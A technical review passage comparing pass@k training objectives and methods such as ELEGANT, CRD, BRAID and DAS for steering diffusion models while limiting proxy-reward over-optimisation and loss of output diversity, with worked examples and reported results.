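Researchers can train a model for pass@k directly instead of sampling more from one trained for pass@1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an increase in p, the probability that a single answer is correct, counts equally on every problem. Training for pass@k weights that increase by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k. A third option is to maximise log p, which weights it by 1/p.

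| Current success rate p | Weight for pass@1 | Weight for pass@8 | Weight for log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | almost 0 | 1.1 |

Training for pass@8 concentrates on hard problems and nearly ignores any problem that the model solves half the time, because pass@8 on such a problem is already 99.6%. This preserves alternative answers but gives up an easy gain in pass@1. None of the three objectives helps when every sampled answer to a problem fails.

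*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trains for the expected best reward in a group of samples, and also works with graded rewards. It reports that this keeps the outputs diverse and helps the model solve more problems. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that if the credit for each sample is its expected improvement to the group's best reward, that credit is never negative, so training would make even poor samples more likely. The paper proposes an estimate of the credit that averages zero, which should make the updates more stable.

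Theory suggests that a higher pass@k must come with a lower pass@1. Under Liu's assumptions, a model that does no worse on any problem must give up the entire gain in pass@1. This trade-off applies only once training has reached the best possible combination of the two, which ordinary training may not do.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that training for a particular k need not give the best result at that k. Its method, MaxRL, is based on log p, whose gradient equals the sum of the gradients of pass@k over all k, each divided by k. MaxRL consistently had a higher pass@1 than REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that targets pass@1. A plausible reason is that MaxRL puts more weight on hard problems, which speeds up learning where there is most to gain, but still keeps some weight on easier problems, which pass@8 does not.

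With graded rewards, the average can fall much further. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 5, and another earns 10 in a fifth of its attempts and 0 otherwise. The second model averages only 2, but the expected maximum of eight attempts is 8.3, so training for the maximum selects it. If the 10 comes from a proxy reward that overestimates quality, the selected model is worse on average and its best samples are overrated.

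## Methods that limit both failures, and how they were tested

Steering can move a model too far from its base, optimise a reward where it is unreliable, or lose variety that the reward does not encourage. Some methods keep the model closer to its base, and others lower the reward of unfamiliar outputs. A third group samples from the tilted distribution instead of maximising a reward, and a fourth rewards variety directly.

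### Steering the starting noise as well as the steps

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, introduced ELEGANT, a fine-tuning method that aims at the tilted distribution. It treats denoising as continuous motion. In each short time dt, the current state x moves by

[f(x, t) + u(x, t)] · dt + random noise of size σ(t),

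where f is the direction the base model would take and u is an extra push that fine-tuning learns. The method maximises the average reward minus the penalty

α · [KL(ν ‖ ν_base) + average of ∫ |u|²/(2σ²) dt].

Here ν_base is the base model's distribution of starting noise, and ν is the fine-tuned model's. The integral is the continuous form of the usual KL penalty on denoising steps.

Most fine-tuning methods don't change the starting noise, so even perfect training can miss the tilted distribution. Suppose a sampler adds so little noise along the way that start A always leads to reward 0 and start B to reward 1, and the base model uses each start half the time. At α = 0.5, the tilted distribution gives B's output a probability of 88%. A model that must keep the original starts can only approach 88% by redirecting the paths from A, which incurs a large KL penalty. The problem shrinks when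 the sampler adds so much noise that the finished sample barely depends on its start.

ELEGANT therefore trains in three stages:

1. Generate samples from the base model and train a network to predict the final reward from the starting noise.
2. Train a second diffusion model to produce promising starting noise, with a KL penalty for leaving ν_base.
3. Learn the push u from these new starts, by backpropagating the reward and the penalty through the denoising steps.

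The clearest test used TFBind, where the reward is how strongly an eight-letter DNA sequence binds to a human protein. Uehara and colleagues knew the true reward but steered with a neural network that approximated it. The table gives average rewards, with α = 0.01 for the two methods that use a KL penalty.

| Method | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without a KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
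| The same, changing only the last fifth of denoising | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The penalty lowered proxy reward by about 0.01 and raised true reward by 0.12. Limiting fine-tuning to the last steps, which also keeps a model close to its base, hardly helped. However, over-optimisation didn't make the sequences worse than the base model's. The base model's sequences had an average proxy reward of 0.45, and the proxy should be fairly accurate on them.

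In a run with α = 0.005, ELEGANT avoided complete collapse but lost about half the base model's variety, measured by the average number of single-letter edits separating two sequences. This average fell from 5.3 to 2.5. It was 2.2 for PPO with a KL penalty, and fine-tuning without the penalty produced the same sequence every time. On a second task, designing fluorescent proteins of 237 amino acids, the proxy reward rose from 0.90 to 0.98 and the average number of edits fell only from 2.4 to 2.2. That task had no true reward to compare with the proxy.

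The measured KL divergence was a poor guide to over-optimisation. On TFBind, guidance had by far the largest divergence, 709 against 82 for ELEGANT, but the smallest gap between proxy and true reward. If the original model produced 65,536 sequences with equal probability, a steered model that always produced the same one would have a divergence of only 11.1. The reported figures are sums of changes along the whole denoising path, so they can be large even when the finished sequences are ordinary.

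### An anchor that tightens as the reward rises

A more recent method changes both what the model stays close to and how strongly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, start from the formula for the tilted distribution. Rearranged, it states that for each prompt

r(x) = β · log[p(x)/p_ref(x)] + a constant,

where p_ref is a reference model and β plays the role of α. Nobody can compute the constant, but it is the same for every image of one prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. If two images have rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 and β is 0.5, the better one should become e, or about 2.7, times as likely relative to the worse one as under the reference.

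Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) trains the model to match these differences within a group of images. It estimates the log ratio by adding noise to a finished image and comparing how well the two models remove it. The method needs no stored denoising paths and no reward gradient.

If the reference model stayed fixed, the current model would eventually move so far from it that the estimated ratios became noisy. CRD therefore lets the reference slowly follow the current model, but each round then tilts a model that earlier rounds have already tilted. If the reference caught up completely every time, ten rounds at β = 1 would amount to a single tilt at α = 0.1. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model to render text and let the reference follow quickly, the images turned into plain text on flat backgrounds.

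To stop this drift, they added a KL penalty towards a fixed copy of the base model that uses classifier-free guidance. Guidance runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, so the image follows the prompt more closely. CRD trains its own model without guidance, for speed. If the fixed copy also ran without guidance, it would generate much worse images, and a strong penalty would pull the model towards them. The guided copy gives better images, but guidance usually reduces variety, so staying close to this copy doesn't preserve all of the base model's variety.

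The strength of the penalty for each image is

β_image = r_image · β_max,

where r_image is the image's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Low-scoring images are free to change, while high-scoring ones stay near the anchor. If the average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.9 during training, the average penalty triples. This suits over-optimisation because overrated images have high scores and so receive a strong penalty. Images that deserve their high scores receive the same penalty, however, since the formula can't tell them apart.

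Zhu and colleagues tested CRD on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is newer than most of the image models in the 2024 studies. They trained the model for GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, and separately for legible text, scored by a text-recognition program. The held-out rewards below come from a different set of prompts.

| Training reward and method | Training score | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
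|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 (objects), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Objects: Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Objects: Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Objects: CRD | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 |
| Text: DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| Text: Advantage Weighted Matching, guided | 0.96 | 5.35 | 0.96 | 22.36 |
| Text: CRD | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

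CRD avoided the severe loss of quality in the DiffusionNFT text model, which had the highest text score in the table but whose ImageReward fell from 0.87 to −0.81. However, the guided version of Advantage Weighted Matching rendered text more accurately than CRD and had higher aesthetic and ImageReward scores; only its PickScore was lower, by a small margin. Flow-GRPO, which applies the GRPO algorithm to flow models, also did well once it had an ordinary KL penalty. The stronger argument for CRD is speed, since Zhu and colleagues report that it converges much faster than Flow-GRPO.

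The comparison doesn't measure diversity, so it can't show whether the anchor prevented diversity collapse. It also gives single averages without intervals, and a change in aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.44 could easily be noise.

### Lowering the reward where data are scarce

A KL penalty keeps outputs ordinary for the base model, but they can still be unlike anything the reward model has seen. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, address this with a method called BRAID. It fine-tunes towards

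p_base(x) · exp((r̂(x) − g(x))/α) / C,

where r̂ is the learned reward and g is an estimate of how wrong it might be.

BRAID has two ways to compute g. The bootstrap version trains three or four reward models on resampled data and uses the lowest of their scores as the penalised reward. The bonus version uses a formula from Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions from the similarity between inputs. With a typical setting, if the reward model's training data contains ten examples identical to a new output, the penalty is about a tenth of what it would be for an output unlike all the training data.

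A short argument shows why the penalty protects against over-optimisation if g is large enough. Suppose the true reward always lies within g of r̂. Then:

1. The penalised reward r̂ − g is never above the true reward, so the steered model is at least as good as its penalised score.
2. The steered model maximises the penalised objective, so no other model has a higher penalised score.
3. Any other model's penalised score is at most 2g below its true score, on average over that model's outputs.

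The steered model's true score, including the KL penalty, can therefore be lower than another model's by at most twice the average g over the other model's outputs. This guarantee is strong only when good outputs resemble the data.

The assumption about g is hard to satisfy. In the earlier four-output example, the proxy scored output D at 5 when its true reward was 0. A penalty of 2 on D alone would stop the damage, because D would no longer outrank C. A penalty of 1.5 would leave D on top, and it would still be selected if α were small enough. The bootstrap version also fails if all its reward models overrate the same output, which can happen when they share an architecture and most of their data.

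Uehara and colleagues evaluated their DNA and RNA designs with a different model from the one used for steering. They randomly split about 700,000 measured enhancers and 300,000 RNA 5'UTRs into two parts. They trained an Enformer-based oracle on one part to stand in for the true reward. From the other part, they removed the best 5% of enhancers and the best 40% of 5'UTRs, then trained the steering reward model on the rest. Steering towards better designs therefore required the reward model to extrapolate, while the oracle's training data included high-scoring sequences.

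Both versions of BRAID produced higher oracle rewards than the same fine-tuning without g, which in turn beat methods that condition a generator on high scores. The paper plots whole reward distributions rather than tabulating averages, so its results show the upper tail of a held-out reward, which few other tests of steering do. The plots don't show whether the best designs are varied, and the paper reports no diversity measure.

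Uehara and colleagues used about 2,400 of the oracle's scores to choose when to stop training and how strong to make the penalty, so the oracle was not fully held out. They could also stop the unpenalised baseline at its best point, which makes the comparison fair, but a laboratory without an oracle could do worse with either method.

Their image experiment shows over-optimisation in more detail. The true reward was the LAION aesthetic score if a vision-language model found the requested animal in the picture, and 0 otherwise. The steering reward was a smaller network trained on 255,490 images that the LAION predictor had scored. The table shows results for the baseline without g at checkpoints during training, with 400 images at each.

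| Checkpoint | Images without the requested animal | Mean true reward | Highest true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 5.79 | 6.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.23 | 7.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 6.87 | 7.60 |
| 3 | 50 | 6.48 | 7.94 |
| 4 | 389 | 0.20 | 7.62 |

The mean true reward falls at checkpoint 3, but the 350 images that are still valid average 7.41, well above the previous checkpoint's mean. The top-10 quantile of the true reward therefore almost certainly still rose, even though one image in eight had lost its subject. At checkpoint 4 the quantile would drop to 0, because fewer than 3% of the images contain the right animal. An upper quantile can miss the start of over-optimisation even when it is computed from the true reward.

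BRAID also scored higher than this baseline on images. Uehara and colleagues found that the vision-language model made no errors on images from the base model, but its accuracy on heavily steered images could be lower.

### Why a KL penalty can still lose whole groups of outputs

The tilted distribution can contain several separate groups of good outputs, and fine-tuning with a KL penalty may keep only some of them. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning in effect minimises KL(model ‖ tilted distribution), which penalises the model heavily for producing outputs that are rare in the tilted distribution but barely penalises it for leaving out common ones.

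The penalised objective equals a constant minus α times this divergence. If the tilted distribution has k equally large groups and the model reproduces only one of them, the divergence is log k, so the objective falls by α · log k. At the α of 0.005 in ELEGANT's diversity test, losing half of the distribution lowers the objective by about 0.0035, which is less than the rounding in the reported rewards. Recovering the missing half would therefore improve the objective very little, even though the true optimum contains both halves.

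Kim and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy model that generates points in several clusters. Reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation missed some clusters of the tilted distribution, while gradient guidance produced points with low rewards. Their method, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), found all the clusters.

### Tempered sampling

DAS does not change the base model's weights. It uses sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which copies promising partial samples and drops others. It differs from basic SMC in three ways.

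- **Tempering.** The sampler multiplies the look-ahead reward by a factor that grows from 0 to 1, following (1 + γ)^s − 1 after s steps. If the factor reaches 1 after 100 steps, it is 0.19 after 25 steps and 0.41 after 50. Early guesses about the finished image therefore have little influence while they are still blurry.
- **Guided steps.** The gradient of the look-ahead reward pushes each sample towards higher rewards before the selection. The weights then correct for this push, so that the batch still aims at the tilted distribution.
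- **Less frequent resampling.** The sampler copies and drops samples only when their weights have become too uneven.

The guided steps can greatly reduce the reweighting needed. Suppose a base model's step draws a number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward equals that number. If reweighting alone is used to match the tilted distribution at α = 0.5, a batch of 60 draws has an effective sample size of about one. If the gradient first shifts every draw up by 1/α = 2, the draws already follow the tilted distribution and all the weights are equal. Real rewards aren't linear, so the shift is only approximately right and some reweighting is still needed.

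Kim and colleagues prove that DAS approaches the tilted distribution as the batch grows, and that tempering never raises an upper bound on the variance of its estimates. But a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller variance, and both results concern large batches, while image generators can usually run only small ones. The evidence for tempering is therefore mainly experimental.

The main test of DAS steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 towards a higher aesthetic score and, separately, a higher PickScore. It scored the images with two held-out preference models, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and measured diversity by the average LPIPS distance between images and by the spread of their CLIP vectors. DAS matched or exceeded the target rewards of two fine-tuning methods, while its held-out rewards and diversity stayed near those of the guidance methods. This is one of the few tests to report target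 rewards, held-out rewards and diversity together. In a harder setting with few reward evaluations, DAS raised both target and held-out rewards by up to 20%, while competing methods lowered the held-out rewards.

Despite the paper's title, sampling from the tilted distribution can still lead to over-optimisation. In the four-output example, the exact tilted distribution at α = 0.5 produced the overrated output 69% of the time. DAS samples the tilted distribution more accurately, but whether that distribution favours good outputs depends on the proxy and the choice of α.

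The starting noise also matters for SMC. *Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) points out that most SMC methods start from ordinary Gaussian noise, where few samples are on course for a high reward. Its method first searches for promising starting noise, then runs SMC from there, and the paper reports significantly higher rewards. This makes the same correction as ELEGANT's second diffusion model, but without fine-tuning.

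### Does SMC lose diversity?

Li and colleagues, who introduced SVDD, found that SMC produced near-identical cats and argue that it loses diversity when used to maximise a reward. Kim and colleagues report that their version keeps it. Differences between the two samplers can explain much of this:

| | SMC in the SVDD comparison | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Next denoising step | From the base model | Pushed by the reward gradient |
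| Reward during sampling | Full strength throughout | Grows from zero |
| Resampling | After every step | When weights become uneven |
| Evidence on diversity | One prompt, judged by eye | Two diversity measures, many prompts |

The resampling schedule alone could matter a great deal. In a batch of 60 with equal weights, about 17 of the original samples still have descendants after five rounds of resampling, compared with two or three after 50. DAS also needs less selection in each round, because the guided steps have already moved the samples towards high rewards.

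Tempering probably helps less directly. It delays selection until the look-ahead values are more reliable, so the sampler discards fewer good samples by mistake. But the sampler must still apply the full preference for high rewards by the end, and copies made late have little time to diverge. Without the guided steps, tempering could preserve many ancestors until late in sampling and then fill the batch with close copies of a few.

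The strength of steering is harder to compare, because the α values for SMC in the SVDD comparison don't seem to be on the scale that Kim and colleagues use. Comparing the methods at equal reward would avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues mention SVDD as a related method that avoids guidance, but their main test of diversity compares DAS with fine-tuning and gradient guidance.

Measured diversity also depends on which images researchers compare. If they keep one image from each SMC batch, those images can be very different even when every batch consists of near-copies. That would satisfy a user who runs the sampler once per image, but not one who wants 60 different cats from a single run. To assess Li and colleagues' objection, researchers need to measure the distance between images from the same batch.

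The two positions are compatible because basic SMC with constant resampling loses variety in small batches, while a sampler with guided steps and less resampling can avoid much of that loss. However, DAS needs a usable gradient, either from the reward itself or from a network that imitates it. For a docking program, which has no gradient, SVDD remains the simpler way to keep samples from replacing each other.

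### Training on the results of a search

A sampler like DAS repeats its search for every new output. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) proposes a method called DAV that stores the results of the search in the model's weights. It alternates between two steps, following a standard statistical procedure known as expectation-maximisation:

1. Search with the current model for a varied set of high-reward samples.
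2. Train the model to reproduce those samples.

The second step changes the training objective that makes ordinary fine-tuning lose groups of outputs. Training a model to reproduce a set of samples normally means minimising KL(samples ‖ model), the opposite direction from the one that Kim and colleagues criticise. If the samples form two equal groups and the model gives no probability to one of them, this divergence is infinite, while the reverse divergence is only log 2. Training therefore strongly penalises the model for missing any group that the search found.

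DAV can't learn from groups that its search missed, so it depends on how varied the samples from that first step are. Repeated rounds could also compound the tilt, as in CRD, if nothing ties the search to the original base model. The method doesn't need a reward gradient and works for discrete data such as DNA as well as for images. The paper claims high rewards and diversity without a heavy search at sampling time, which would make DAV useful for generating many samples for the same reward.

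### Paying for variety

All the methods so far preserve variety only to the extent that the base model or the search provides it. A more direct approach adds a diversity bonus to the objective:

average reward + λ · average distance between two samples.

Take the earlier example of image A with reward 8 and image B with reward 7.9, and let the distance between them be 1. If the model produces A with probability q, the best value is

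q = 0.5 + 0.025/λ,

up to a maximum of 1. With λ at 0.05 or below, the model still produces only A. At λ = 0.1 it produces A 75% of the time, and at λ = 0.5 the figure is 55%. A bonus that is slightly too small therefore has no effect on the optimum, and the right size depends on the differences between rewards, which vary from prompt to prompt.

In reinforcement learning with groups of images, a natural diversity bonus for each image is its average distance from the others in its group. Zhu and colleagues describe DiverseGRPO as one of several recent GRPO variants that use richer objectives than a single score per image. They caution that these variants add assumptions and can be more sensitive to errors in the reward or the model.

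A diversity bonus can create such errors, because a model can exploit a distance measure just as it exploits a reward. A broken image differs more from its neighbours than a good one does, so it receives a larger bonus, and training favours it unless the reward for quality outweighs that bonus.

Even when the distance measure is sensible, a bonus for average distance can also reward a model for collapsing into two groups at opposite extremes. Suppose outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two outputs is their difference. Spreading the outputs evenly gives an average distance of 1/3, but putting half at 0 and half at 1 gives 1/2. A high Vendi score would be harder to achieve with only two groups.

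A diversity measure that is part of the objective can no longer serve as an independent check. Researchers who train with LPIPS distances, for example, should evaluate with DreamSim or by showing batches of images to people. This precaution is the same as using a held-out reward and has the same limit, since two distance measures may both miss the same problem.

### The results side by side

The table includes only the tests that compare rewards. Arrows point from the base model to the steered model.

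| Method and task | Steering reward | True or held-out reward | Diversity | Form of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELEGANT, DNA binding | 0.45 → 0.99 | True reward 0.88, against 0.76 without a KL penalty | Edit distance 5.3 → 2.5, in a run with a smaller α | Means with a margin |
| ELEGANT, fluorescent proteins | 0.90 → 0.98 | None | Edit distance 2.4 → 2.2 | Means with a margin |
| CRD, requested objects | 0.63 → 0.93 | PickScore 22.34 → 22.48 | Not in the comparison | Averages |
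| CRD, legible text | 0.59 → 0.92 | PickScore 22.34 → 22.40 | Not in the comparison | Averages |
| BRAID, DNA and RNA | Not the basis of comparison | Oracle reward above unpenalised fine-tuning | None | Plots of distributions |
| DAS, aesthetic score and PickScore | Similar to or above fine-tuning | HPSv2 and ImageReward near guidance methods | Near guidance methods | Plots of reward against other measures |

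The methods can't be ranked from these tests, which use different base models, rewards and amounts of steering. ELEGANT has the most direct evidence against over-optimisation, but on sequences of only eight letters. DAS has the broadest evidence on images, covering both held-out rewards and diversity. CRD used the most recent base model, but its tests address only over-optimisation.

None of these comparisons includes a top-10 quantile with a confidence interval, and on some tasks a quantile of the proxy reward would add little. On DNA binding, the average proxy reward was 0.989 for ELEGANT and 1.0 for the model without a KL penalty, so the top-10 quantile would be close to 1 for both. But ELEGANT produced a range of sequences with an average true reward of 0.88, while the other model produced the same sequence repeatedly. A quantile of the true reward or the number of distinct sequences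 would distinguish them.

The methods change different parts of the process, so researchers can combine them. BRAID's penalised reward could replace the plain proxy in DAS. The penalty would then address errors in the reward, while DAS's search would address the loss of separate groups. DAV could then train a model on the samples that this search finds. This combination would need several reward models and a batch of partial samples for every search, and any mistake shared by all the reward models would affect every stage.
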